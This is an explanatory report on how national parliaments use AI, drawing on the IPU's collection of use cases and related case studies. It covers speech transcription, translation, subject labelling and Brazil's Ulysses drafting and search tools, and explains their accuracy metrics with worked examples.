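# AI in national parliaments: the use cases and case studies of the IPU's Centre for Innovation in Parliament

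## What the Centre published and how the entries are written

National parliaments have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for routine work with text and speech, such as writing up debates, labelling bills by subject, comparing amendments and answering questions about law and procedure. The IPU's Centre for Innovation in Parliament has published much of the public documentation on these tools, most of it written by parliamentary staff.

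The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) is the global organization of national parliaments. It began in 1889 as a small group of parliamentarians, and the IPU's *About us* now counts 183 member parliaments. In 2018 it launched the Centre for Innovation in Parliament (the Centre) so that parliaments could share what they learn about digital tools, according to Digital Watch's *Inter-Parliamentary Union*. The Centre works through hubs, which are groups of parliaments that share a region, language or subject. A national parliament coordinates each hub. The Brazilian Chamber of Deputies coordinates the Parliamentary Data Science Hub (the Hub), which covers AI. *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), the IPU's summary of the Hub's 2026 meeting in Rome, describes the Hub's members as "a group of advanced parliaments", so their experience is a poor guide to the average legislature.

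In April 2024 the Brazilian Chamber brought together experts from parliaments and the IPU in Brasília to outline common guidance on AI. According to the IPU's *About the Guidelines*, that meeting led to the Guidelines for AI in parliaments (the Guidelines), which the IPU published in December 2024. They cover governance, ethics, risk and project management. Parliaments also wrote short descriptions of particular AI systems, which the Centre gathered into a companion volume, the IPU's *Use cases for AI in parliaments* (2025) (the collection).

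The first twelve entries, all from the Italian Chamber of Deputies, are dated 28 May 2024. According to the publication dates in the index, there were 49 entries by mid-July. Chile's Chamber of Deputies added twelve in September, Brazil's Federal Senate five in October and Bahrain's two chambers six on 19 November. The Centre published the collection in December 2024 and issued a further edition in January 2025. That edition probably added the last seven entries, numbers 066 to 072. These come from Canada's House of Commons and Brazil's Senate, neither of which is in the list of contributors in the IPU's French edition.

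Since then the Centre has turned to case studies. Early in 2026, *Issue 25* of the Centre's bulletin announced a booklet of parliamentary AI case studies as a key output of the Rome meeting. By mid-November 2026, the latest titles on the IPU's *Artificial intelligence* page included a separate publication, *Case studies for AI in parliaments*, but no new edition of the use cases. The counts in this report use the January 2025 edition, which has 72 entries in its index.

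### Use cases and case studies

In its introduction to the collection, the IPU explains that a use case "describes how a system should work", whereas a case study is "a descriptive text of an actual project's implementation". Parliaments write use cases to plan and build systems and to decide how to measure them. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether parliamentary AI works, because a parliament can write a use case before any code exists.

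It is hard to tell how many of the 72 systems exist. On the web page that introduced the first batch, also titled *Use cases for AI in parliaments*, the IPU wrote that parliaments had already approved, tried out or prototyped some of the systems, while others "remain at the stage of an idea". The template has no field for this status. Some authors include it anyway. The European Parliament, for example, wrote in its entry on subject labelling that the model runs "in a production environment". More often, entries use the present tense whether the system is in daily use or still only an idea.

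People often call the whole collection "case studies", and the IPU also mixes up the terms. On the same web page, it suggests that a parliament might base a small trial on "a case study on AI-driven document analysis", which is a use case by the IPU's own definition. Each entry ends with a legal notice that the text is provided "as is" and that neither the IPU nor the author accepts responsibility for its use.

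Accounts of real projects mostly appear elsewhere, including in the IPU's *Innovation Tracker*, the Centre's quarterly bulletin in English, French and Spanish. Any parliament may contribute to the bulletin, which had reached its 26th issue by July 2026. A typical issue contains a handful of short articles. Issue 25 has four: the Spanish Senate's assessment of its own AI maturity, a Swiss pilot of AI indexing and retrieval in the Parliamentary Library, Indonesia's phased digital programme, and the certification of AI management in Bahrain's Council of Representatives.

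The Centre also runs a webinar series, Transforming Parliaments, and puts the recordings and written takeaways online. It held more than 20 sessions between 2021 and September 2025, according to the IPU's *CIP updates* (2025). In one session in September 2025, speakers from Austria, Canada and Germany explained how they map possible uses of AI across a parliament. Another, in February 2026, presented what the IPU calls two parliamentary case studies, from the Senates of Spain and the Netherlands. A video showcase of excerpts from the series contains 69 presentations from 29 parliaments, on AI and a range of other subjects, including cloud computing and remote voting.

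These articles and talks are better evidence than a use case because they usually describe something that has happened. But parliaments are mostly describing their own work, and they include some plans too. For example, the IPU's *Innovation Tracker issue 26* has an article on the Lok Sabha, India's lower house. The summary says the accuracy of its translation tools is "steadily improving" but gives no figure. It also mentions a planned transcription system that "will run live from the upcoming session".

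### Who wrote the 72 entries

The index sorts the entries into six categories. A recount by category and by the author's country gives the following.

| Category | Entries | Italy | Chile | Brazil | Bahrain | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification systems | 12 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Bill drafting and amendments | 21 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Transcription and translation | 17 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
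| Chatbots and user support | 13 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Public engagement and open parliament | 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity and application development | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 72 | 32 | 12 | 11 | 6 | 11 |

The eleven entries under "Others" come from the European Parliament (3), Finland (3), Estonia (2), Canada (2) and Israel (1). Of Italy's 32 entries, 20 come from the Senate and 12 from the Chamber of Deputies. Of Brazil's 11, six come from the Chamber and five from the Senate. Parliaments in three countries wrote 55 of the 72 entries, about three quarters. All 72 come from eight countries and the European Parliament.

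The size of a category is weak evidence of demand for that kind of tool. Bill drafting is the largest category, but 17 of its 21 entries come from Italy and Chile. Transcription and translation is smaller, but all eight countries contributed to it. The IPU's description of the public engagement category emphasizes "the analysis of large volumes of public submissions", yet only one of the seven entries, from the Brazilian Chamber, analyses what citizens have written. The other six help people search, navigate or visualize parliamentary and related data, and five of those are from the Italian Senate.

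The boundaries between categories are loose. An Italian entry on drafting verbatim reports by speech recognition is listed under bill drafting, and an Estonian one on live subtitles is listed under chatbots. The 72 entries also overlap a good deal. For example, both Italian chambers describe a tool that puts amendments into voting order, and both, like the Brazilian Chamber, have one that groups or scores amendments by similarity.

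The collection may contain fewer than 72 different texts. The index lists entry 040 as a tool from the Italian Senate that checks bills and amendments against drafting rules. At the corresponding place, page 76, the table of contents has "Entity recognition and tagging in legislative texts", the title of entry 039, which it already lists at page 31. The editors seem to have repeated entry 039 where entry 040 should be.

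### One entry from top to bottom

Every author fills in roughly the same form, and entry 001 is a typical example. The IT department of the Italian Chamber of Deputies wrote it in May 2024. It concerns policy and control acts on government, the documents members use to scrutinize or direct the executive. Staff label each act by subject so others can find it later. The labels come from EuroVoc, the EU's thesaurus of more than 7,000 subject terms, which covers the 24 official EU languages.

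The *objective* is to have a machine-learning model propose the labels. Developers give a program many examples, called training data, which here are acts that staff have already labelled. The program then adjusts itself until its output resembles the staff's labels, without anyone writing the rules by hand. The adjusted program is the model. Under *actors*, the department lists the Chamber's business units and the classification system itself. The *prerequisites* are a database of existing documents to train on, knowledge of EuroVoc and a trained model.

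The *scenario* is the core of the form, and it has four steps:

1. A new act enters the database.
2. The model suggests the most suitable EuroVoc labels.
3. A member of staff accepts or changes the list.
4. The system stores the final labels as metadata, meaning data that describe the document.

Step three is human review: a person checks the AI's output, and can correct it, before anyone uses or publishes it.

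The only *expected result* the department lists is more efficient labelling. It lists five *potential challenges*. The dataset may be unbalanced, with thousands of acts on taxation, for example, and only a few on fisheries, so that the model learns the common labels well and the rare ones badly. The model may be a neural network, in which case people cannot tell from its many internal numbers why it chose a label. Training may take a long time. The model may mislabel unusual documents. It may also overfit, learning the peculiarities of its training examples so closely that it does poorly on new ones. Under both *data requirements* and *integrations with other systems*, the department lists only the database of acts.

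The last field is *success metrics*. The department would measure how much less time staff need to classify acts, what percentage of acts go through without any human change to the labels, and how quickly the system responds. The entry gives no values for these measures, and the form has no place for them. Without a figure for how long labelling took before, a later reader could not work out the time saved. The second measure is also ambiguous, because a high percentage could mean that the model is accurate or that busy staff have stopped checking.

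Other entries follow the pattern with small variations. Many add a field for *alternate flows*, which sets out what happens when the normal sequence fails. In the Italian Senate's version of subject labelling, for example, the system prompts the user to verify and correct a text that it cannot classify with confidence. A few entries include numerical targets. Finland's parliament wanted AI to convert its documents from 2001 to 2014 into its newer data format. It required 98% of the resulting content to be correct and warned that with poor accuracy, the manual corrections could outweigh the benefit. The target makes this entry far more useful than most, because results can be checked against it, but it doesn't show whether the Finnish system reached 98%.

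Contributors also copied from one another's entries and from their own. Entry 007 repeats entry 001 almost word for word, but for a different kind of document. Entry 012 describes a system that splits the report of a plenary sitting into subjects. It lists the accuracy of "the AI chatbot" among its challenges, though the system has no chatbot. Copied lists of risks are better read as reminders than as findings from a trial.

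### Basic technical terms

Some further terms recur across the entries and the accounts of real projects.

*Speech recognition* is software that turns live or recorded speech into text. The usual measure of its quality is the *word error rate*. Someone compares the machine's text with an exact transcript, adds up the words that the machine substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I), and divides by the number of words actually spoken (N):

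word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

If a member speaks 200 words and the software gets six wrong, drops three and adds one, the error rate is 10/200, or 5%. Every error counts equally, so a missing "not" raises the rate as much as a missing "the", even though omitting "not" can reverse a member's position in the parliamentary record.

A *large language model* is an AI model, trained on very large amounts of text, that can write, summarize and answer questions. It produces an answer piece by piece, each time adding something that plausibly comes next, so the answer can be fluent but false. A *hallucination* is plausible output that is false or has no basis in the source, such as a reference to an article of law that does not exist.

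An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A model produces these lists so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. "Raise the fine" and "increase the penalty" share only the word "the", so a keyword search would miss the connection, but their embeddings are close together. To measure how close they are, software commonly treats the two lists as arrows in space and calculates the angle between them. A smaller angle means the texts are more alike. Comparing embeddings is one way to group hundreds of amendments or find old bills that resemble a new request.

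*Retrieval-augmented generation* combines the last two ideas. The system searches a chosen set of documents for the passages that best match the user's question, often by comparing embeddings. It then gives the question and those passages to a language model, with instructions to answer from the passages. Brazil's Senate describes such a system for federal laws, internal regulations and questions of order. This method gives the model text to base its answer on and lets the user check the source. The model can still hallucinate, since the search may return the wrong passage or the model may misread the right one.

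*Shadow AI* refers to AI tools that members or staff use without their parliament's approval, such as a private chatbot account into which someone pastes a draft report.

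## Transcription, translation and subject classification

### Estonia's HANS system

Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, began using speech recognition for its verbatim reports in autumn 2020, after two years of work. The system, HANS, combines software from the Estonian company Finestmedia with speech recognition from Tallinn University of Technology, according to Esko (2020), in *Estonian parliament uses speech recognition technology to create verbatim records*. HANS had therefore been running for almost four years when the Riigikogu wrote its use case, entry 016. The IPU's *AI-powered verbatim records system (HANS)* (2024) sets out these steps for a plenary sitting:

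1. HANS records the speeches and sends them to the speech recognition software in 10-minute clips.
2. The software drafts the text and identifies the speaker.
3. HANS joins the clips and adds punctuation, speakers' names, agenda items, links to the votes, and video links with time codes.
4. Editors check the text and correct it.
5. HANS publishes the corrected transcript on the Riigikogu's website.

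For committee meetings, officials upload a recording and get back a punctuated text with the speakers' names, which they use to prepare the minutes. Staff can also transcribe by hand if they need to.

Much of the convenience comes from step three, which needs little AI. The agenda items come from the Riigikogu's document system and the links to votes from its voting system. A parliament with the same speech recognition software but no such databases would get a much plainer product.

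The Riigikogu set one numerical target, a word error rate below 10%. If members speak at 130 words a minute, a 10-minute clip has 1,300 words. If the software substitutes 80 words, drops 35 and inserts 15, the rate is (80 + 35 + 15) / 1,300, or 10%. The editor would then have 130 errors to correct, about one for every five seconds of speech, and more than 3,000 in a four-hour sitting.

The Riigikogu's entry does not give HANS's error rate. Tests of other Estonian speech recognition systems suggest that 10% is realistic but not assured. *Estonian speech recognition and transcription editing service* (Olev and Alumäe, 2022) reports 6.9% on broadcast conversations, which would mean about 90 errors per clip. For live captions, *Automatic Closed Captioning for Estonian Live Broadcasts* (Alumäe, Kalda and colleagues, 2023) reports 8.5% on television news and 13.4% on talk shows. The Riigikogu also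 uses live captions, produced by Kiirkirjutaja, a program that also runs on live public broadcasts (ERR News, *AI platform takes part in national e-dictation, throws in a few errors*). Sittings include prepared speeches, which resemble the news, and heated exchanges, which are closer to a talk show, so an average for a whole sitting could hide a large difference between the two.

### How other parliaments vary the process

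Identifying speakers is often harder than transcribing what they say. The IPU's *AI transcription in parliaments* (2025), a guide for small and medium-sized parliaments, describes three ways to do this. Staff can note each speaker's name and time by hand, software can recognize members' voices, or software can separate the voices for staff to name. The guide lists Estonia under the manual method, although the Estonian parliament, the Riigikogu, wrote in its own entry that the software identifies the speaker.

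Canada's House of Commons uses the manual method described in entry 066 of the IPU's collection. An officer records who is speaking and in which language. The speech recognition software uses these notes and the audio to produce a draft, which an editor corrects against the recording. If the officer makes a mistake, a few sentences can end up in the wrong part of the meeting.

Brazil's Federal Senate identifies speakers by voice instead (entry 071). Its software divides a recording by speaker (diarization), then matches each voice to one of the 81 sitting senators. The Senate needs a recording of every senator to train the model, and will presumably need new ones after each election. Staff would still have to name other speakers themselves, such as expert witnesses at committee hearings. The transcripts are stored in Escriba, the Senate's system for managing transcription work. An analyst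 can start from the AI draft or, if it is poor, discard it and transcribe the recording as before.

Canada's second system, entry 067, gives members, witnesses and interpreters a live transcript during the meeting. The software detects the language being spoken and sends the text to an app on devices that the House manages. No editor checks the text first, because the House wants the delay to be close to the Canadian broadcasting regulator's standard for closed captions. The system also covers closed and secret meetings, so it runs on the House's own hardware. If it fails during a public meeting, participants can use the ordinary captions, but closed meetings have none.

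A parliament can keep its audio in the building without spending much. The IPU guide estimates that a local transcription server costs $5,000 to $15,000 to set up. A cloud subscription costs up to $500 to set up and $20 to $150 per user per month, but the recordings go to an outside company. A multilingual system with interpreting booths and broadcasting costs $150,000 to $500,000. Training, and connecting the software to existing systems, can add to these costs.

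The Shura Council, the upper house of Bahrain's parliament, wants its software to handle dialect (entry 065). The software transcribes the weekly sitting, names the speakers and uses a dialect dictionary to replace Bahraini dialect words with standard ones. Editors review the text, and members then receive it digitally as a first draft for approval. A second model sorts the finished transcripts by topic and looks for earlier debates on the same subject.

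Replacing dialect words with standard Arabic makes accuracy harder to define. The Council plans to compare transcripts with "spoken content", but a correct replacement would count as an error in a word-for-word comparison. To avoid this, the Council would need a reference text in standard Arabic or a separate count for dialect words. A standard word may also differ slightly in meaning or tone from the one the member chose, and editors can catch this only if they listen to the recording as well as read the draft.

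Israel's parliament aims to reduce hand problems, such as repetitive strain injury, among its stenographers, which no other transcription entry mentions as an aim (entry 047). The audio goes to the speech recognition software during the sitting, and stenographers correct the text segment by segment. The parliament would measure processing time, word error rate and whether the system can handle several recordings at once, but it lists no measure of injuries. Correcting a draft should take less typing than writing one, but the difference could be small if the draft is poor.

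### Failures that parliaments expect

New words are the most predictable problem. The Riigikogu expects to add vocabulary and retrain its model from time to time. Italy's Chamber of Deputies gives the example of "COVID-19", a term that members suddenly used constantly and that no older model had been trained on. Names are also difficult. Brazil's Senate warns that its software may get a senator's name wrong, and Canada's House of Commons expects trouble with the names of people and electoral districts. These errors affect a small share of words, but they can make passages harder to find because people search a parliamentary record by name.

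The Canadian software also favours English and may produce text in the wrong language. The House lists hallucination as a further risk in both its entries. An invented sentence can be harder to spot than a garbled word, which usually looks wrong on the page, because it may fit the debate perfectly. It also has little effect on the word error rate, since ten invented words in a clip of 1,300 add less than one percentage point.

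Brazil's Senate describes two problems with newer generative models that accept audio as well as text. First, such a model may return a different transcript each time it processes the same recording. Rerunning a clip to fix one passage may change others, and a test result from one run may not hold for the next. Second, the model may block its output when it detects harmful content. This could leave gaps in the official record, because parliaments regularly debate terrorism, sexual violence and hate speech, and a senator may quote a threat to condemn it.

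Several parliaments plan for these failures. The Shura Council's editors can ask for a new transcription of a bad section, and the Canadian House and Brazil's Senate can return to manual work. Returning to manual work requires enough staff who can still transcribe from scratch, but the Riigikogu has said it aims to need fewer of them.

### What happened in use

The most useful published results come from Canada. In September 2025, *The AI journey of the House of Commons of Canada* (Lindia, 2025) listed speech recognition and machine translation among several tools in use or in testing. Lindia wrote that some areas of the House's work were "seeing some measurable benefit" but gave no measurements.

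Seven months later, *AI for Parliamentary Transcriptions* (Frappier and Evraire, 2026) compared the House's expectations with its experience. The House had expected faster transcripts, less manual effort, a simpler workflow and consistent gains across its products. First drafts do arrive faster, but the output needs "significant validation", editing still takes a lot of effort, and performance differs between debates and committees. Speakers who mix English and French cause problems, as does the gap between spoken and written French. The paper also lists "translation vs transcription" as a difficulty, which fits the House's earlier concern about output in the wrong language.

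The House's account gives no error rates or staff hours, so the size of the gain is unknown. Still, it deserves more weight than a typical success story, because the House is reporting that its own project fell short of expectations. The account also explains why a low error rate may save less time than expected, since an editor has to check the whole clip whether it contains 50 scattered errors or 130.

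Three shorter accounts in the IPU guide are more positive. Angola's National Assembly processes an hour of audio in ten minutes on a system with no internet connection and has moved staff from manual transcription to other work. Chile's Chamber of Deputies uses Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, for live transcription and can publish transcripts the same day. Fiji's parliament works in English, Fijian and Hindi but so far uses AI only to caption the English. The guide calls all three successes. None of the accounts includes an error rate or editing time, and the Chilean one does not give the time publication took before Whisper.

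### Translation, summaries and podcasts

A parliament can use a language model to translate or shorten a text. The Italian Senate's entry on translation (035) describes a system for documents that its office staff need in another language. Staff submit a document through a portal, and the system identifies the languages, tidies the text and its format, and translates it. If the text contains an unusual term, the system pauses until a person has checked the term. A human translator then reviews the whole translation, and the system returns the final version and logs the job.

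The early check on terms is sensible, since a mistranslated legal term can recur throughout a document. But it helps only when the software treats the term as unusual. Common words with a special legal meaning are a greater danger, because the translation may read smoothly and still be wrong. One of the Senate's measures is the share of translations that need "minimal human intervention", which is as ambiguous as the share of subject labels that staff leave unchanged.

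India's parliament uses AI to make its proceedings accessible in all 22 of the country's scheduled languages, according to the IPU.

Finland's parliament wants to help people get through long documents, which run from 10 to 1,000 pages (entry 044). When it publishes a committee report, for example, a generative AI assistant writes a summary. Speech software then produces an audio version that people can listen to while walking or driving. The entry describes no human check of the summary before release. In the Italian Senate, by contrast, a member of staff reviews and completes each AI-drafted summary of a sitting (entry 032).

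As a safeguard, Finland's parliament checks random samples and allows an error rate of at most 1% for summaries and 2% for audio files, but it does not define an error. The 1% target is demanding if one false statement makes a whole summary count as wrong, and much easier to meet if the parliament counts wrong sentences or words. A summary can also mislead without containing a false statement, for instance by leaving out a committee minority's objection.

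Sample size also matters. If 1% of summaries contain an error, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing no errors. Staff would need to check about 300 summaries and find no errors to be 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%. That could take more than a year for a parliament that publishes a few long reports a week.

### Subject labels at the European Parliament

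The European Parliament's classifier (entry 013) suggests EuroVoc subject labels, as the Italian tool in entry 001 does, but the Parliament has published far more about it. Its developers took a language model called EUBERT and trained it further on more than 3.2 million documents. When a user enters a document, the classifier returns labels with a confidence score for each. It works in all 24 official EU languages and flags documents in any other language as unsupported.

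*Eurovoc Multilabel Classifer*, the documentation for the European Parliament's subject classification model, includes a short English passage on abuses by Myanmar's armed forces. The model gives the passage a score of 0.98 for "human rights", 0.97 for "Burma/Myanmar" and 0.58 for "political violence". It has 7,331 possible labels, yet it is small enough to run on ordinary computers and processes 2,000 characters in about a fifth of a second.

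To measure accuracy, developers compare the model's labels with those already attached to documents that they kept out of training. They count the labels that match (true positives, TP), the labels that the model added wrongly (false positives, FP) and the labels that it missed (false negatives, FN). The prefix "micro" means that they add up these counts across all documents and labels before calculating the score:

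micro F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a few documents have ten correct labels between them. The model proposes eight labels, of which six are correct. Then TP is 6, FP is 2 and FN is 4, so micro F1 is 12 / (12 + 2 + 4), or about 0.67. A perfect score is 1. Because micro F1 pools the counts for all labels, common labels dominate the result. A model could do well on a common label such as taxation, badly on a rare one such as fisheries, and still have a high micro F1.

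In entry 013, the European Parliament lists "Micro F1 score (threshold value: 0.46)" as a success metric. The threshold is almost certainly the confidence score that a label needs in order to count, rather than a minimum F1 score, which would be a low target. The documentation reports a micro F1 of 0.8345 and lists the threshold in a separate column. For an older model that works only in English, the Parliament reports a micro F1 of 0.7233 with a threshold of 0.34. The entry therefore includes a test setting but no target for accuracy.

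With a high threshold, the model proposes fewer wrong labels but misses more correct ones. The documentation includes a Bulgarian text about the EU dairy sector, for which the model's highest-scoring suggestions are "reform of the CAP" (the EU's common agricultural policy) at 0.38 and "milk" at 0.35. Both are apt, but a threshold of 0.46 would leave the text with no labels. The live service's default of 0.16 would keep five. One example can't show that the model is worse in Bulgarian, but it is a good reason to publish results for each language. The Parliament names accuracy across all 24 languages as a challenge.

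The European Parliament has also reported a slightly lower micro F1 of 0.8188 on the same version of the dataset, which is another reason for caution about the 0.8345 score. The test documents also came from the same collection as the training documents, so a national parliament with different texts might get worse results. The European Parliament has since kept expanding its training material. Its public EuroVoc dataset, updated in December 2025, has 5.82 million rows. Another parliament could test the open model on a few hundred of its own documents before relying on it.

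### Converting Finland's old records

Finland's parliament has records in two formats, a problem it must deal with before any labelling (entry 046). Records from 2001 to 2014 are in SGML, an older format for marking the parts of a document. Those from 2015 onwards are in the newer XML and have a different structure, so one search cannot treat both sets alike. The parliament plans for a software supplier to remove faulty data, then give AI tools the old records with examples of the desired result. The supplier checks the converted data one type of relationship at a time, such as the link between a bill and its documents, and parliamentary staff who know the material check samples.

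The 98% target would allow 20,000 errors in a database with a million items. A link from a bill to the wrong document would matter far more than a misplaced heading, because each record looks correct on its own and the error could mislead a researcher for years. Random sampling gives both errors equal weight, so staff would do better to set a stricter limit for links, dates and votes than for layout.

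## Drafting, legislative search and citizen comments: Ulysses and comparable systems

The Brazilian Chamber of Deputies uses AI when its staff draft a bill, when members amend it and when citizens comment on it. It calls this group of tools Ulysses, after Ulysses Guimarães, who presided over the assembly that wrote Brazil's 1988 constitution.

### How Ulysses grew

Apolitical, an online network for public servants, reports that Ulysses launched in 2018 and grew out of an accessibility tool from about 2013. Its case study is a secondary account written with help from AI. The Câmara dos Deputados' own project page, *Ulysses*, lists research papers from 2021 to 2024 and offers open code for several modules. The Chamber developed the methods with researchers at the University of São Paulo and several federal universities.

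The Chamber of Deputies reports that it launched a new stage of Ulysses in 2025, with AI for administrative and legislative routines. Apolitical dates the launch to December and describes it as a programme for the whole institution. The Chamber adopted policies on AI and data governance and gave staff access to outside models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT. It also added tools that sort proposals, send them to the right committees and flag possible conflicts with the constitution.

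The heaviest demand falls on the legislative consultancy, the office of specialists who draft bills and do research for members. Apolitical puts its workload at more than 20,000 requests a year, which is plausible given the Chamber's own figures. According to the Câmara dos Deputados' annual management report, the *Relatório de Gestão*, its legislative and budget advisers produced 9,102 draft proposals, 6,062 draft opinions for rapporteurs and 6,371 studies, notes and answers to queries in 2025. That makes 21,535 documents, including about 18 draft proposals for each of the 513 deputies. This total is only roughly comparable with Apolitical's figure, since one request can lead to several documents and the total includes the budget advisers' work.

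### One request for a bill

Most requests are only 10 to 40 words long. *An Information Retrieval Pipeline for Legislative Documents* (Souza, Vitório and colleagues, 2021) gives an anonymized example in which a member asks for a bill to restore the Brazilian labour code's ban on outsourcing a company's core activity.

The consultancy has specialists in 22 subjects, so the request first has to reach the right group. In the IPU's collection, the Chamber describes a model trained on past requests and the groups that handled them (entry 019). The model suggests up to three groups, and for this request labour law would presumably come first. If one suggestion scores above 90%, the system sends the request on automatically. Otherwise, a member of staff checks the suggestions and releases the request. Apolitical mentions only the human check.

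The 90% threshold applies to the model's own score, and the Chamber does not report how often suggestions above it are correct. Its only success metric is top-1 accuracy, the share of requests for which the model's first suggestion is correct. This metric suits the automatic route but is too strict when a person chooses the group, because a correct suggestion in second place still helps them.

Once the request arrives, the expert needs to know what already exists. Souza and colleagues write that many requests duplicate laws or proposals already under analysis, and that checking for this takes the consultants a great deal of effort. The search tool in entry 020 works as follows:

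1. The expert selects the request.
2. The system turns it into a search query and can add context, such as the laws and bills that the member cites.
3. It searches a database of existing bills and earlier requests.
4. It lists 12 or more documents, with the most similar first.
5. The expert marks each document as relevant or not, and can add relevant ones that the system missed.

Step two requires software that recognizes references to laws in short, informal texts. *CDJUR-BR* (Brito, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2023) summarizes an earlier project in which people marked such references, along with names, places and dates, in 154 of the Chamber's bills and 800 requests. The better of two models trained on this material reached an F1 score of about 81%.

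The marks from step five affect later searches. If experts found a bill useful for one request on outsourcing, for example, the system can move it up the list for the next request on that subject. This works only if busy experts keep rating documents, and the Chamber says that encouraging them to do so is a challenge.

### How the search finds similar texts

Embeddings can connect the outsourcing request to an old bill that refers only to "contractors". Suppose a model describes each text with just two numbers, although real models use hundreds or thousands. The request gets (0.8, 0.6), the bill on contractors gets (0.6, 0.8) and a bill on fishing licences gets (0.6, −0.8). To compare two texts, the software multiplies their first numbers, multiplies their second numbers and adds the results:

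- request and contractors bill: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- request and fishing bill: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (−0.8) = 0

In this example 1 is the highest possible score, so the contractors bill goes to the top of the list.

The Chamber proposes to judge the results mainly by recall and precision. *Recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the system finds. *Precision* is the share of the documents it returns that are relevant. If the database has eight relevant documents on outsourcing and the system returns 12 documents, six of them relevant, recall is 6/8, or 75%, and precision is 6/12, or 50%. The Chamber also lists R-precision, which counts only as many of the top results as there are relevant documents, in this case eight. If five of those eight results are relevant, R-precision is 5/8, or about 63%.

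For an expert who wants to avoid duplicating a bill, recall matters more than precision. A few irrelevant results take some minutes to read, whereas a missed bill can lead to a redundant draft. Recall is also harder to measure, because someone has to know about the relevant documents that the system did not find. If the Chamber relied only on experts' ratings of the listed results, it would overestimate recall. Letting experts add missing documents helps, but only when they know of them.

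### The 2021 search test

Souza and colleagues tested search on 48,555 bills with 295 real requests. They used BM25, which scores a bill by the words it shares with the request, and no embeddings. Rare words count for more than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. With the paper's settings for the standard formula, a word that occurs five times in a bill of average length adds about 1.9 times as much to the score as it would if it occurred once.

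For each request, the researchers checked whether the resulting bill was among the first 20 results. On unprocessed text, the best version of BM25 found it 67% of the time. They then converted the text to lowercase, removed punctuation, accents and very common words, reduced the remaining words to their stems, and matched pairs of words. This raised recall to 73.56%.

Some requests contained nothing the system could search for. One reads, in full, "Parliamentarian requests approval". Others refer only to an attachment or an earlier request. The researchers report a recall of 0.94 after excluding 34 such failures and seven more in which the request did not match its recorded bill.

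The higher figure, 0.94, is uncertain because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. A recall of 0.7356 on 295 requests means 78 misses, but the researchers count 55. They get 0.94 by excluding 41 of those 55, which leaves 14 misses among 254 requests. The same exclusions would leave 37 of the 78 misses, and recall would be about 0.85.

The test also differs from the consultants' daily work, in which they look for older bills on the same subject as a request. In the test, the correct answer was the bill later written from the request, which does not exist when a consultant starts searching. That bill probably repeats some of the request's words, so the test may have been easier than the real task.

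### Amendments and citizens' comments

If the outsourcing bill goes forward and members propose hundreds of amendments, the Chamber's next tool can group them by meaning (entry 021). It creates an embedding for each amendment, clusters amendments with similar embeddings, and displays the clusters as lists, word clouds or points in a three-dimensional plot. Members and experts can change the number of clusters. They can also name the groups they want, such as "penalties" or "small firms", and have the system assign each amendment to one.

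The system has to rebuild the clusters when new amendments arrive, so an amendment may move to another cluster overnight. Amendments with opposite aims can also end up in the same cluster, because an amendment to double a fine and one to halve it may have very similar embeddings. The Chamber's two success metrics, the amount of user feedback and a visual check of the plots, would not show how often this happens. An expert could sort a sample of amendments by hand and compare the result with the system's clusters.

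Citizens can comment on bills through online polls on the Chamber's website, and any analysis of these comments must distinguish support from opposition. The tool in entry 023 splits the comments into sentences and groups those that make a similar point and take the same side. A member or a communications officer can then see the main arguments for and against a bill without reading every comment.

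Splitting comments into sentences makes sense because one person may like a bill's aim and dislike its cost. But the size of a group then reflects the number of sentences, so someone who writes ten sentences can count ten times. Because people also choose whether to comment, the size of a group is a poor measure of public support, though the tool can show which arguments people make.

Separating the two sides automatically requires *stance detection*, which means classifying a text as for or against something. Cerqueira, da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Not only what, but also when*, trained a Portuguese language model for this. They had only 1,209 labelled comments from the Chamber, so they added 67,271 political comments from a multilingual collection, which they translated by machine. The model reached an F1 score of 0.73 on test comments from both sources and 0.85 on the Chamber's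 comments alone.

The Chamber's small dataset made a large difference. A model trained only on the translated comments scored 0.54 on the Chamber's. Another parliament would be wise to label some of its own comments before using such a tool. The 0.85 is approximate, since the researchers kept 15% of each dataset for testing, which is about 180 of the Chamber's comments. They also used only comments labelled for or against. Real comments include questions, jokes and remarks on other subjects, and a model with only those two labels will classify these as one or the other.

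Cerqueira and colleagues also sorted comments by topic and tracked topics and stances over time. They tried this on two bills from 2020, one against fake news and one on a minimum salary for nurses. A chart of stances over time could help a member notice that opposition grew after a particular change to a bill, which a single total would not show.

### Transcription, the website and Ulysses Chat

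Ulysses also transcribes recordings (entry 022). The Chamber began with Microsoft's cloud service in 2023 and switched to OpenAI's Whisper in 2026, according to *Inteligência Artificial e Transcrições Inteligentes* (Figueiredo, 2026). Figueiredo heads the department that produces the official record. Editors correct the draft transcript before it enters that record.

Another module sorts bills, laws, news, speeches and studies into broad themes such as health or technology, so that the website can generate a page for each theme (entry 018). No one checks the themes beforehand, but staff can correct them afterwards, and the Chamber wants to use these corrections to retrain the model. The Chamber expects problems with new topics and with a gradual, unnoticed loss of accuracy. It counted 111.8 million visits to its website in 2025, so a wrong theme on an important bill could mislead many people.

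Ulysses Chat is for internal use. According to *Ulysses chat* (August 2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, the Chamber built it because staff could no longer find information fast enough on the intranet and were turning to outside chatbots. To get useful answers from those, they would have had to upload large numbers of internal documents, creating privacy risks. An outside chatbot might also apply the wrong rules.

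Ulysses Chat answers questions using the Chamber's rules, manuals, budgets and personnel procedures, along with bills, speeches and voting records. It uses the organizational chart for context, which could help it distinguish a librarian from a committee secretary when different rules apply to them. The chat runs on several AI agents, with a separate layer to handle privacy, auditing and questions outside the system's scope. More than 250 staff took part in testing.

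In its second phase, which had begun by August 2026, Ulysses Chat is starting to carry out some internal processes directly in the Chamber's other systems. This makes errors more serious, because a wrong entry in a personnel system may go unnoticed until it affects someone's pay, whereas a person can check an answer about leave against the manual.

### Voting order in Italy and legal judgements in Chile

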